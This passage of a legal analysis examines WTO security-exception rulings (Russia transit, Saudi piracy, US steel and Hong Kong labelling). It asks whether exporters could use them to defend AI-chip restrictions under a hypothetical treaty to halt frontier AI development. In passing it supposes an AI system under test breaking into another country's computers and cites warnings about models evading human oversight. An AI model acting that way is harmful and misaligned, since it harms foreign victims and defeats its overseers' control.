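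Even if the security exception were self-judging, an injured country would still have some remedy. It could bring a "non-violation" complaint under GATT, arguing that a measure deprived it of a benefit of the agreement without breaking any rule. If it won, it could seek compensation or another adjustment, but the respondent would not have to withdraw the measure. USTR quoted the American delegate of 1947, who said that nobody could challenge action under the security exception as a violation, but that an affected member should still be able to seek redress. On this view, Country Z could ask for compensation for the chips it did not get, but could not have the refusal declared unlawful.

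### Why the panel claimed the power to review

The WTO panel accepted that the grammar could support the American reading, but rejected that reading because of the provision's structure. The three headings limit the freedom that paragraph (b) gives a member, and those limits would have no effect if the member could also decide whether its action fell under a heading. The panel also thought that the headings describe facts an outsider can establish, such as whether there is a war and, from the dates, whether a government acted during it.

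The agreement's purpose supported the same conclusion. GATT is meant to make trade conditions secure and predictable, and the panel thought that letting a member's obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member" would defeat this purpose. It concluded that invoking Article XXI is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

The drafting history gives this conclusion reasonable support. USTR objected that the American delegate's remarks in Geneva concerned the older New York text, which lacked "which it considers". That is a fair point about his answer to the Dutch, but the negotiators already had the new wording, and the same delegate told Australia that the disputes procedure would apply to it. His remark about redress also helps the United States less than it appears to, because he was speaking of action "not in conflict with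 the terms" of the exception, and somebody still has to decide whether the action meets those terms.

The panel surveyed disputes going back to 1949 and found no common understanding of Article XXI. In 1982 ten governments, including those of Brazil, Pakistan and Poland, opposed the sanctions on Argentina in GATT's Council or expressed concern about them. That November GATT's members agreed to inform one another as fully as possible of security measures, and declared that countries affected by them kept their full rights. The panel also noted that until 1989 GATT could set up a panel only by consensus. A government that claimed in 1982 to be the sole judge of its security could therefore also block a panel from considering the question. By 2018 the European Union had changed its position and argued for review.

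### The panel's test

The ruling divides the decision between the panel and the member that invokes the exception.

| Question | Who decides | What the member has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | That the emergency existed in fact |
| Did the member act during it? | The panel | That the dates match |
| What essential security interests were at stake? | The member, in good faith | Enough detail for the panel to see that they are genuine |
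| Is the measure linked to those interests? | The panel, but only lightly | That the link is not implausible |
| Was the measure necessary? | The member | Nothing further |

The panel considered these questions before looking for a breach, reversing the usual order. It reasoned that an emergency changes the circumstances in which a measure must be judged, so it did not first have to ask whether Russia's restrictions would have been lawful in normal times. It then examined some of Ukraine's claims anyway, in case of an appeal, and thought that in normal times Ukraine would have shown a breach of the transit rules.

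The panel defined an emergency as a situation of armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state". The situation must give rise to defence or military interests, or to an interest in maintaining law and public order. The events of 2014 easily met this definition. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 70 to 26, with 77 abstentions, for a resolution that condemned the occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions on armed conflict. The panel also cited the sanctions against Russia as evidence of how grave the situation was. It declined to consider who was responsible, so Russia could rely on an emergency that many governments thought it had caused.

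The timing was simple. Russia had introduced every restriction between November 2014 and July 2016, while the emergency continued.

The panel held that essential security interests are those that relate to "the quintessential functions of the state", which are protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. Each member generally defines these interests for itself, because members in different places perceive threats differently. But it must do so in good faith, and may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest to escape its obligations. The further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specifically the member must explain its interests. Russia had never explicitly named its interests, but it had referred to the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because there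 was armed conflict in Ukraine.

Good faith also governs the link between the measure and the security interests. The panel asked whether the restrictions were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The timing supported this, because the detour through Belarus became compulsory on the day the agreement provisionally took effect. The panel agreed that the restrictions were a direct response to the agreement, but called this "only a partial explanation". Ukraine's turn towards the European Union, the breakdown with Russia and the sanctions were all part of the same series of events. The 2014 restrictions served to stop traders from evading Russia's import bans, which Russia had imposed in response to sanctions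 over the same crisis.

A measure with a commercial trigger can therefore still pass the test, so the halt treaty would not fail just because it aims to recruit members as well as promote safety.

Once Russia had passed these steps, the panel left the question of necessity to Russia. It did not ask whether a milder restriction would have protected the border equally well. For an exporter of AI chips, this is the main attraction of Article XXI. If the exporter could establish an emergency and a plausible link, it could choose a membership condition over a safeguards condition without having to defend that choice, which the general exceptions would require it to do.

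### Security crises and economic quarrels

Russia won because its emergency was close to what the panel called the "hard core" of war or armed conflict. The panel distinguished such emergencies from the political and economic conflicts that members often have with one another, which may be urgent or serious without being emergencies in the sense of Article XXI. The article also lists war, weapons, military supplies and nuclear materials, which all involve defence, so the panel reasoned that an "other emergency" should raise similar concerns. Without this limit, a government could escape almost any trade obligation by calling a commercial dispute a crisis, which is what the Dutch delegate had feared.

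In 1975 Sweden imposed quotas on imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, arguing that the decline of its shoe industry threatened its planning for a wartime emergency. Several governments doubted that GATT allowed this, and Sweden ended the quotas on leather and plastic shoes in 1977. USTR argued that Sweden had appealed only to the "spirit" of Article XXI and never formally invoked it. If so, the episode shows restraint in using the security exception more than abuse of it.

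The panel found that members had generally used heading (iii) with restraint, mostly for armed conflicts and acute international crises, but it gave this observation no legal weight. According to a 1958 US government memorandum quoted by Pinchis-Paulsen, no one had yet invoked the heading, despite the Berlin airlift, the Korean War and the closing of the Suez Canal.

### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

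A year later, a different panel applied the same test and found against Saudi Arabia on one of two points. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017. The Qatari company beIN held exclusive rights to broadcast major sports events in the region. According to the Washington International Trade Association (WITA), an operation called beoutQ was pirating beIN's channels, and beIN could not find a Saudi lawyer to take action. Qatar's evidence in *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (WTO, 2020) included photographs of beoutQ decoder boxes on sale in Saudi shops and posts about Saudi municipalities showing beoutQ's World Cup broadcasts in public.

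Qatar complained under the TRIPS Agreement, the WTO's treaty on intellectual property, whose Article 73 contains a security exception in nearly the same words as GATT Article XXI. According to *WTO: Panel Report on sports piracy in Saudi Arabia* (IRIS Legal Observations), the panel found two sets of breaches. Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from enforcing its rights through the Saudi civil courts and had not applied criminal procedures to beoutQ, despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction were running it.

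Saudi Arabia said it was protecting its people, institutions and territory from terrorism and extremism, which it accused Qatar of supporting. The panel accepted this as an essential security interest and agreed there was an emergency, as the Saudi Gazette reported. The panel also accepted the obstacles to hiring a lawyer, because they fitted Saudi Arabia's policy of no dealings with Qataris. Saudi Arabia followed this policy so strictly that it refused to interact with Qatar even in the WTO proceedings, so the panel had to replace the usual organisational meeting with written consultations.

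The exception did not, however, excuse Saudi Arabia's breach in failing to prosecute beoutQ. The panel could find no plausible connection between leaving beoutQ alone and protecting Saudi Arabia from terrorism. Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without anyone in the country dealing with beIN or any other Qatari. The piracy also harmed many companies and sports bodies that had nothing to do with the quarrel, such as FIFA and the English Premier League.

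The panel ruling on Saudi Arabia's intellectual property measures has less authority than the one on Russia because the WTO's members never adopted it. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when the Appellate Body had no members available to hear the case (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). Still, later panels on American steel tariffs and origin marking also refused to treat the security exception as entirely self-judging.

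### Whether the plausibility step is circular or too weak

Before the Russia transit ruling, USTR had objected to any test of good faith. It asked what evidence, apart from a government's own belief, could show that the government honestly considered its action necessary. On this view, a panel that accepts the belief has reviewed nothing, and a panel that questions it replaces the member's judgment with its own, so a good-faith test "collapses into the same self-judging test" that the United States favoured.

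The objection works against a test of sincerity, but the two panels did not ask what officials in Moscow or Riyadh believed. They compared the measure with the emergency, and both are matters of record. The beoutQ ruling is the best evidence that this comparison can change the result, because Saudi Arabia had a genuine emergency and security interest but still lost on the measure unrelated to either.

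Ukraine's position suggests the opposite complaint, that the test is too lax. Ukraine had asked the panel to check for a rational relationship between each restriction and Russia's security, and whether Russia "could reasonably arrive at the conclusion" that the restrictions were necessary. The panel required only that the link not be implausible, and it accepted security interests that Russia had merely hinted at. Under that test, a government at war with its neighbour could probably justify almost any restriction on the neighbour's trade.

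In wartime this may be what the drafters wanted, since the American delegate said that nobody would deny a country at war the right to determine its own security interests. The panel applies a stricter review earlier, when it decides for itself whether there is an emergency. A reasonableness test would also have brought panels close to judging necessity, which even Ukraine accepted was primarily for the member to decide.

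The panel's reasoning has another circularity that is harder to dismiss. The panel defined an emergency partly by the defence and public-order interests that arise from it, but then let Russia point to the emergency as evidence of those interests. This does little harm in a war, when the emergency and the interests are both obvious. If the danger were unfamiliar, the exporter would have to describe its security interests in detail, and a panel would have to rely on much the same description to decide whether an emergency existed.

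## The US steel rulings and whether danger from AI is an emergency

Russia and Saudi Arabia each had an open rupture with the country that complained. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled on American tariffs on steel and aluminium and an American labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, neither of which involved such a rupture. The United States lost on both measures because the panels found no emergency in international relations. A government defending a halt treaty would face the same difficulty, since its case would rest on a danger very unlike a war.

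### The steel tariffs and a late claim of emergency

In January 2018 the US Department of Commerce reported that imports of steel and aluminium were "weakening our internal economy" and so threatened national security. According to *Trade* (Raja, 2022), a news report on the rulings, the department reasoned that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, and that the country can make enough of it in a national emergency only if its mills survive in normal times. It said that imports were closing mills and that global excess capacity, led by China, would close more. On 8 March President Trump imposed extra duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. Later proclamations exempted some countries, set quotas for others and raised the duty on Turkish steel to 50 per cent.

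The same three panellists heard the complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye (DS544, DS552, DS556 and DS564) and readily found breaches in all four cases. According to the WTO report on China's complaint, the duties exceeded the limits that the United States had promised to respect, and the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea were advantages that Article I required it to give all WTO members. In the other three cases, the quotas also broke Article XI. The outcome therefore depended on whether the security exception justified the breaches.

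The United States at first named no emergency because it maintained that Article XXI was self-judging. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a post on the international economic law blog IELP Blog, traces how this position shifted. In 2020 American lawyers wrote that published information about the tariffs "could be understood to relate most naturally" to the emergency heading. That September they defined an emergency as a situation of danger or conflict in political or economic contact between nations that arises unexpectedly and requires urgent attention. In January 2021, at the end of the second hearing, they argued in the alternative that there had been such an emergency. They said that steel overcapacity was the worst in the industry's history and that the damage might be difficult to reverse without immediate action.

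The panel read "war" as armed conflict and held that any other emergency must be "at least comparable in its gravity or severity". It found that the displacement of American steel by imports and the harm to American producers were domestic problems, not matters of international relations. Overcapacity was international, but governments were discussing it in the G20, the G7 and the OECD. The panel acknowledged these discussions and found no tensions that affected relations between states critically or seriously enough to qualify as an emergency.

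That reasoning is a problem for a halt treaty. The United States argued that it had to act before the damage became irreversible, which is close to the usual argument for stopping AI development early. A superintelligence would threaten far more than one industry, so the exporter could much more easily show that the threat was severe enough. But the panel also counted diplomatic cooperation as evidence against an emergency, and a halt treaty would be an unusually ambitious example of it.

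The panel considered the United States' late evidence and found it insufficient on its substance, so IELP Blog's suggestion that the United States might have won if it had argued the emergency clearly and earlier seems doubtful. IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* (2022) asks a better question, which is what the panel would have done if the United States had pointed to China, the Middle East or the war in Ukraine as situations for which it needed steel, and predicts the same result. For AI chips, though, a government might well prefer to rely on an existing war than to persuade a panel that a technology has created an emergency.

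### The labelling rule for Hong Kong

On 14 July 2020, after China had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, President Trump determined that the city was no longer autonomous enough to deserve separate treatment under several American laws. As a result, its goods had to be marked as originating in China instead of Hong Kong. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, filed a complaint. In conclusions circulated on 21 December 2022, the panel found a breach of GATT Article IX:1, the rule against discrimination in marks of origin (WTO 2022).

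To decide what counts as an "emergency in international relations", the WTO panel compared the agreement's official English text with the French and Spanish ones, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that the phrase means a situation "of the utmost gravity", in effect "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between states or other participants in international relations. The panel imagined a scale from friendly dealings to a complete break. Most political tensions, even quite serious ones, would fall too far from the break to count.

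Parts of this reasoning would help an exporter of AI chips. The panel said that the emergency need not begin in the invoking member's territory or in its relations with the complainant. A war between two other countries could suffice. The panel also declined to say that an emergency must involve defence interests, although it expected that one normally would. Most usefully, it said that a panel should look at how far relations have deteriorated and should not judge the merits or truth of the alleged cause.

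The panel had evidence both for and against an emergency over Hong Kong. Twenty-one governments had expressed "deep concern" about attacks on the city's press. Some countries had suspended extradition treaties, and the European Union, which had restricted some of its own exports, told the panel there were significant signs of an emergency. But the United States and Hong Kong still had working agreements on taxation, parcel delivery and air services, and Congress had expressly left imports out of the sanctions it authorised in 2020. Hong Kong still took part separately from China in 24 international bodies, and the panel saw no evidence that anyone had acted against China itself. It accepted that relations had suffered but found they had not come close to breaking down. Fortune (2022) reported that the United States did not intend to remove the labelling rule.

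### How the rulings differ from the transit case

| Ruling | Situations that count as an emergency | Evidence that weighed most |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions (2019) | Armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state | A UN resolution referring to armed conflict; sanctions against Russia |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | Situations at least comparable to war in gravity or severity | Governments were discussing overcapacity in international forums |
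| US labelling rule for Hong Kong (2022) | A breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states or other participants in international relations | Governments restricted some dealings with Hong Kong and continued others |

The Hong Kong panel thought that the earlier panels on Russia and Saudi Arabia had shared its understanding, despite their slightly different definition. That fairly describes those two disputes, but the difference could decide a case about AI. Suppose AI systems crippled a country's banks and power grid and no foreign government was to blame. The country might well be in "general instability", with its public order at risk, even though its relations with other states had not worsened. The transit panel's wording could cover this situation, but the Hong Kong panel's probably could not.

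A later panel could choose between these rulings, since WTO panels are not formally bound by one another. The legal scholar Tomohiko Kobayashi, in a study on the Japanese trade ministry's website (小林 (2024), in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*), notes that the steel panel mentioned the transit and Saudi rulings in only three footnotes and never relied on them for its interpretation. An exporter would prefer the transit ruling because its wording is the most generous and WTO members adopted it, whereas the United States blocked the adoption of the 2022 reports by appealing.

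Critics think the 2022 panels made the exception too hard to use. IELP Blog (2023) argues that the rulings leave it only for extreme situations, although governments now see security more broadly. The post on the steel case adds that the panel made no allowance for a government that restricts trade for security reasons while it negotiates. Kobayashi finds it unclear why an emergency has to be comparable to war, and notes that states can break off most relations and still cooperate on some matters, which makes a "breakdown" hard to identify.

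These objections have some force for a halt treaty, because the coalition would be refusing chips to outsiders while urging them to join. It would be strange if the refusal became easier to defend once the coalition stopped talking to them. But the Hong Kong panel was cautious because political, economic and environmental tensions are always present, and if any of them could count as an emergency, governments could invoke the exception at any time.

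### Whether danger from a technology can be an emergency between states

Under the Hong Kong panel's reading of "emergency in international relations", an exporter citing danger from AI has to show that the danger has damaged relations between states. Showing that the danger is great is not enough. An asteroid heading for the Earth, for example, would be an emergency in the everyday sense, but it would not meet the panel's definition if it brought governments closer together.

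An exporter's best argument would start from the drafters' belief that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that shared this belief would have to treat an unmonitored data centre abroad much like a foreign missile site. Protecting its people from such a threat would count as an essential security interest under the transit ruling, and the threat would match war in gravity, as the steel panel required.

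The treaty itself would be evidence. Dozens of governments, including rivals such as the United States and China, would have recorded in it that unrestricted AI development threatened them all, and that would carry more weight than one exporter's opinion. The transit panel relied on a General Assembly resolution in a similar way, and the Hong Kong panel agreed that the views of other affected countries are relevant. The exporter might not even have to settle how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about widely. A panel that followed the Hong Kong ruling would examine how the alleged danger had affected relations between states, not whether the danger was real.

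Country Z's case would be strongest on that last question. It would ask the exporter to name the states whose relations had broken down. Before the treaty, the United States and China were rivals in AI that traded with each other and let their companies build larger models. After the treaty, they would be inspecting each other's data centres under a common authority. Country Z could say that neither situation looks like a breakdown in relations, and that the second looks like the opposite. It could add that governments that saw AI development as comparable to war would not have allowed it on their own territory until they signed the treaty.

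The treaty would therefore be evidence of both danger and good relations. An exporter could reply that the treaty limits a crisis without ending it, as an armistice does. States under an armistice may still be in a latent armed conflict, which the transit panel included in its definition of an emergency. This reply would be strong if the treaty had followed a confrontation, such as a threat by one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres. If the treaty had followed several calm years of summits, a panel would probably see a group of states managing a shared risk, as they were with steel.

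Incidents would help the exporter only if governments reacted to them as hostile acts. If an AI system under test in one country broke into computers in another, the exporter could show the panel when it happened, who the victim was and which border the system had crossed, but the panel would also consider how the governments responded. If the victim's government had recalled its ambassador, imposed sanctions or put its forces on alert, the incident would be evidence of an emergency. If the developer had apologised and engineers on both sides had exchanged technical reports, it would be evidence of a risk being managed in the ordinary way, and even a series of such incidents might show only that AI is dangerous, not that there was an emergency.

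An exporter's intelligence agencies might also know of a hidden training run that they could not disclose without revealing a source. Article XXI(a) allows a member to withhold such information. In the Hong Kong case, the United States argued that a panel must therefore not read the emergency heading in a way that forces disclosure. The WTO panel answered that paragraph (a) could at most explain why a member had not provided certain sensitive facts. The member still had to name the heading it relied on and show that its conditions were met. An exporter would therefore have to build its case on public events, as Russia did by alluding to a widely known war.

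### Anticipated dangers and dangers that last for decades

No superintelligence exists, so the exporter would be acting against something that may happen. Article XXI requires action "taken in time of" an emergency, and the steel panel read this as requiring a link in time between the measure and the situation. A forecast of a future emergency would not meet that requirement.

A present crisis about a future danger could count as an emergency. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba. Their relations had broken down even though nobody had fired the missiles. The Hong Kong panel cited a similar case, the trade controls that the United States imposed before it entered the Second World War. The word "near-breakdown" also leaves some room for prevention. The exporter's defense requires that governments already be in serious conflict over AI,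 even if the disaster they fear is years away.

Another complication is that the panels used dictionary definitions that describe an emergency as something that arises unexpectedly, whereas researchers have warned about superintelligence for decades. An exporter could answer that the speed of recent progress was unexpected. The United States made a similar argument about steel, saying that a "production revolution" could lead to unexpected developments, but the panel was not persuaded.

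Duration is a larger problem, because the coalition would want its controls to last for as long as chips can train dangerous systems. The text sets no time limit. Russia's emergency had lasted more than two years by the end of the period the panel considered, and some armed conflicts last for generations. But a return to normal relations would threaten the defence. After ten years of a successful halt, Country Z would presumably have embassies in the party states, flights to their capitals and a large trade with them in everything except advanced chips. The United States lost over Hong Kong on roughly this kind of evidence. The danger from AI might still be as great as when the treaty was signed, but a panel would struggle to find a near-breakdown in relations.

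The exporter could reply that it "took" its measure when it adopted the rule, so the rule stays protected after the crisis ends. No panel has had to decide this, because Russia's emergency was still going on when the panel examined its restrictions. The reply works poorly for a licensing system, because officials make a new decision on every order.

Article XXI's treatment of nuclear materials also suggests that the emergency heading was not meant for lasting dangers. When the drafters finished the text in 1947, they already knew that nuclear technology could threaten many states indefinitely, and they gave fissionable materials a separate heading. A member may take action relating to those materials at any time, without showing an emergency. The Hong Kong panel remarked that this heading and the one on arms concern subject areas, not the gravity of a situation. If a lasting technological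 danger already counted as an emergency, the nuclear heading would have added much less. This argument isn't conclusive, since treaty provisions often overlap. Still, it suggests that governments wanting permanent control over AI chips would do better to add a heading for them than to claim an emergency that lasts decades.

### What governments have said about AI

Official statements could help either side, depending on which ones a panel considers. In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. At a follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers said severe risks could come from models able to evade human oversight, but China did not sign that statement.

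These texts would show that governments had recognised the danger well before any halt, which would help rebut a charge that the exporter had invented it to cover a trade policy. But they are weak evidence of an emergency. The Bletchley Declaration called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that cooperation was the best way to address them. A panel could compare it with the G20 and OECD papers on steel overcapacity, or with the deep concern that 21 governments expressed about Hong Kong.

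China's October 2023 position is even more awkward for a coalition that China would help to lead. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for AI to remain under human control, but it also opposed forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and creating barriers in the AI supply chain. Country Z would quote this opposition and ask how a halt coalition with a chip embargo differs from such a group. China could answer that it meant clubs formed for commercial or ideological advantage, not a treaty open to all states. It would then have to explain why a state that accepts monitoring but does not sign gets no chips.

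American statements from 2025 would weaken an American defence. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed to export American AI technology "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Country Z could cite this phrase to argue that Washington had treated chip access as a reward for siding with the United States before it called AI an emergency.

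None of this would bind the exporter, since governments may change their minds when the facts change. But a panel would give most weight to what the exporter said and did around the time of the refusal. An exporter relying on an emergency would want a dated declaration from before the chip controls began, describing the events that led to it. In the Hong Kong case, by contrast, the press-freedom statement came more than a year after the labelling rule.

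Excerpts in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) show that in the transit case China accepted that panels could review the exception and argued that members must invoke it in good faith. China also urged the panel to be extremely cautious and spoke of a member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. A Chinese exporter could accept both parts of that position. Even if a government contradicted its earlier arguments, this would probably not defeat its case. Kobayashi recounts that Russia argued against review when Ukraine sued it and for review when it was challenging the American steel tariffs. The United States protested, but Kobayashi sees no rule that holds a government to the arguments it made in another case.

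### Country Z, which threatens nobody

Suppose the exporter does show that a crisis exists, but with a country other than Country Z. For example, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty is building a very large data centre and refuses all inspection, and the coalition has threatened to destroy the data centre. Can the exporter rely on this crisis to refuse chips for hospitals in Country Z, with which it has no quarrel?

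The emergency exception can probably cover trade restrictions on a country that poses no threat itself. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021), a filing in the steel cases, argued that the text does not require the war or emergency to involve the acting member directly. The Hong Kong panel agreed that the emergency could arise in relations among a wider group. The text also does not mention the country affected by the measure. In 1940 the United States controlled exports to many countries that posed no threat to it.

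The dispute would then move to the link between that crisis and Country Z. The exporter would naturally argue that chips sold to a friendly country may end up in the hostile one. The transit panel accepted a similar explanation for Russia's restrictions of 2014. This argument would be plausible enough if Country Z had weak customs controls or refused to say where its chips were, but much less convincing if it let inspectors count them every month.

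Without such a third country, the exporter would have to claim an emergency in its relations with Country Z itself, and on present facts that claim would almost certainly fail. Staying out of a treaty is an ordinary exercise of sovereignty. Refusing to sign might annoy the coalition, but relations would still be near the friendly end of the Hong Kong panel's scale.

The exporter might strengthen its defence by making relations worse on purpose. Neither the transit panel nor the Hong Kong panel asked who had caused the crisis, and the Saudi panel treated the severing of diplomatic, consular and economic ties as strong evidence of one. A coalition that expelled Country Z's diplomats and cut off all trade might therefore have a better defence than one that refused only chips. A panel could use the duty of good faith to avoid this perverse result.

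An exporter could instead rely on an existing war, as the post on the steel case imagined. It could easily show that the war was an emergency, but it would still have to connect the war to a weather service in a country that is not fighting in it.

### Good faith and plausibility under each condition

If a panel found an emergency, the exporter would still have to pass the tests of good faith and plausibility. Russia could be vague about its security interest because its emergency involved armed conflict. Danger from AI is far from that, so the exporter would have to name its interest precisely. "Preventing harm from AI" would be too broad, but the panel could compare the measure with an interest such as "preventing anyone from training a model above 10²⁴ operations without inspection."

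The judgments below assume that the emergency exists and that it concerns the uncontrolled training of very capable AI systems.

| Condition | Link between the refusal and the danger | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Military-use condition | Keeps chips from armed forces, but lets civilian companies train dangerous models | Likely; medium confidence |
| Safeguards condition | Refuses chips whose use nobody could check | Very likely; high confidence |
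| Membership condition, if the outsider rejects monitoring | The same as for the safeguards condition | Very likely; high confidence |
| Membership condition, if the outsider accepts monitoring | Depends on the treaty's other duties and on pressure to join | Uncertain; low confidence |

The military-use condition fits this emergency less well than its familiarity suggests, because it does not restrict civilian laboratories. But a measure can be plausible without removing the whole danger, and armed forces are an obvious concern in a crisis between states.

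A safeguards condition makes the exporter's refusal easy to explain, because without monitoring, nobody outside the facility would know whether the chips were training a prohibited model. Country Z could object that remote measurement or smaller shipments would be enough, but the transit panel left the question of necessity to the member invoking the exception.

The same deference would help with the membership condition, but the exporter would still have to explain what danger the refusal addresses once inspectors can see what the chips in Country Z are doing. The best answer is that the draft's ban on research into more efficient training methods would not bind a country that accepts only chip monitoring, and a large stock of chips would make experiments in such research easier. This argument isn't implausible, although the monitoring might itself reveal the experiments.

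Good faith could be the more serious obstacle, because Country Z would look for a commercial motive. The exporter could say that, unlike a government sheltering its steel mills, it loses money on every order it refuses. But the draft initially lets outsiders rent chips in party states, so a company that could not buy 10,000 chips might have to pay an American or Chinese cloud provider instead. Country Z would call this a captive market. The exporter would reply that inspectors can reach a data centre in a party state. That answer is reasonable until Country Z offers inspectors the same access at home.

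Even proof of a commercial benefit should not defeat a security defence by itself. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States of America* (2021) argued in the steel dispute that a security measure may aim to protect an industry if national security depends on that industry. The panel found no emergency, so it did not have to apply the good-faith and plausibility tests. The transit ruling suggests that a mixed motive is acceptable if the security interest is real.

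### Refusal as pressure to join

Country Z would cite the draft's commentary to argue that the exporter is refusing chips as a bargaining tool rather than for protection. A refusal can be both, because governments use economic pressure to change the conduct of states they consider dangerous, as they did with the sanctions on Russia. If each new party accepts inspections and research bans, pressure to join the treaty could reduce the danger even when the refused chips would have been harmless.

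This argument has no obvious limit. If pressure is enough to link a refusal to the danger, the coalition could refuse to trade bananas or medicines as easily as chips, since any loss might persuade Country Z to sign. A panel would have good reason to ask for a connection between the danger and the goods themselves. The European Union proposed a similar test in the transit case. According to Weiler and colleagues, it argued that a panel should check whether the action was "capable" of protecting the security interest from a threat. The transit panel's own test was looser, and the Saudi panel accepted a policy of avoiding all dealings with Qataris. But Saudi Arabia had broken with Qatar completely, so the panel could see that each refusal to deal was part of that break. A coalition on friendly terms with Country Z would have no comparable policy to point to.

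AI chips would pass a test based on the goods, because they are the means of building what the treaty forbids. Restricting the 28-nanometre processors that the draft also covers is harder to defend. A country needs them for phones, cars and washing machines, and they would be a very poor way to train a frontier model. The exporter could argue that a determined state might combine large numbers of them, or use the equipment that makes them to start an advanced chip industry. The argument about equipment is plausible, but for finished phone chips, a panel might well conclude that the coalition's only realistic purpose was to pressure Country Z into joining the treaty.

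The drafters could reduce this risk by limiting the restriction on outsiders to AI chips and the equipment for making them. They would lose some leverage but have a much stronger argument on plausibility.

### Sales to favoured outsiders

Country Z would also collect evidence of what the exporter sells to others. Those sales would matter if they contradicted the exporter's explanation. Discrimination alone would not defeat the security exception, because Article XXI has no rule against it and a government may trust some countries more than others.

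A sale to a country that neither joins the treaty nor accepts monitoring would do the most damage to the exporter's claim of good faith. Suppose the exporter refuses Country Z but ships 100,000 chips to an ally in return for investment, on the model of US deals with Gulf governments. If unmonitored chips outside the treaty are an emergency, the ally's chips are part of it. The exporter might say that its intelligence services know the ally well. Without some such reason, a panel could infer that the danger was not the real ground for refusing Country Z.

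Such a sale could also weaken the claim that there is an emergency. The Hong Kong panel took selective restrictions as a sign that relations still worked. In the steel cases, the president had invited countries with a security relationship to negotiate alternatives to the duties. The resulting exemptions breached Article I, and the United States could not justify them. An exporter that negotiates exceptions country by country makes its claimed emergency look like a bargaining tactic.

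Supplying Taiwan under inspection would weaken the exporter's case in a different way. It would be consistent with a real fear of uncontrolled training, but would show that the exporter considers monitoring sufficient for at least one territory outside the treaty. The exporter would then have to explain why Country Z is different. It might point out that Taiwan has declared that it accepts the treaty's principles, or that Taiwan cannot easily join while Country Z can. If Country Z then made the same declaration and admitted the same inspectors, almost the only remaining difference would be its right to sign, and it is hard to see how having that right makes the chips in its hospitals more dangerous.

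## The military-supply exception and today's chip controls

A government that cannot prove an emergency could rely on heading (ii) of Article XXI(b), which applies in peacetime as well as in war. It covers trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war" and trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". No panel has interpreted these words. The Hong Kong panel said that the heading does not concern the gravity of a situation. Jaffe infers from this that a panel would apply it less strictly than the emergency heading, and considers it the best American defence of the chip controls that China has challenged at the WTO.

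AI chips are probably not "implements of war". Ikeda (2023), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, limits the phrase to things designed or mainly used for war. Otherwise it would cover even a soldier's shoes, and the words about supplying a military would be redundant. On this reading, the phrase covers a chip built to military specifications but not a powerful commercial chip. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, doubt that the text separates chips so clearly, but they also take the phrase to mean equipment intended for combat. An H100 that runs hospital software does not fit that description, so an exporter would have to connect its sale with supplying a military.

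### Iron ore for Japan

The March 1947 draft of the clause, which *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces, did not contain the words "directly or indirectly". Svetlicinii and Su recount that Harold Neff of the US War Department proposed the phrase to the American delegation, which voted it down for fear that other governments would abuse it.

Negotiators restored the words "directly or indirectly" in August because of a concern raised by Australia, which had banned iron ore exports in 1938 in the belief that Japan would use the ore for military purposes. The Australian delegate doubted that the ordinary smelting works that bought the ore counted as a "military establishment", so Australia asked for a separate exception for export bans that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that "you could restrict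 almost anything in the world on that ground", and Canada and Norway had similar worries. The United States offered to restore the earlier words instead. Its delegate explained that the clause covered a sale if the exporting member "is satisfied" that the purpose was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately". Australia then dropped its proposal.

This exchange shows that goods can pass through civilian factories and still count as military supply, but that a general contribution to another country's strength is not enough. The negotiators refused to write an exception that broad. They also did not think a government had to wait for a crisis. Belgium suggested that the emergency heading already covered Australia's case, but the other delegates did not agree.

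The example may be a poor guide to goods with mostly civilian uses. Ikeda cites Japan's national steel plan of 1939, in which the army and navy needed 1.43 million tons and ordinary civilian users 1.27 million. In the United States in 2010, defence took about 3 per cent of the steel supply. A government that banned ore exports to Japan in the late 1930s could reasonably assume that much of the ore would end up in weapons, but a government today would need to know something about the buyer before assuming the same about chips for a commercial data centre.

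### Whose purpose counts

The English text attaches the purpose to the trade, which suggests that the intentions of the buyer and seller matter. Ikeda concludes that the clause does not cover goods that reach an army by coincidence or through the traders' carelessness alone, because the traders must to some extent know where the goods are going. The French text refers instead to goods "destined" to supply the armed forces, which slightly favours a test based on where the chips will end up over one based on what the traders intended.

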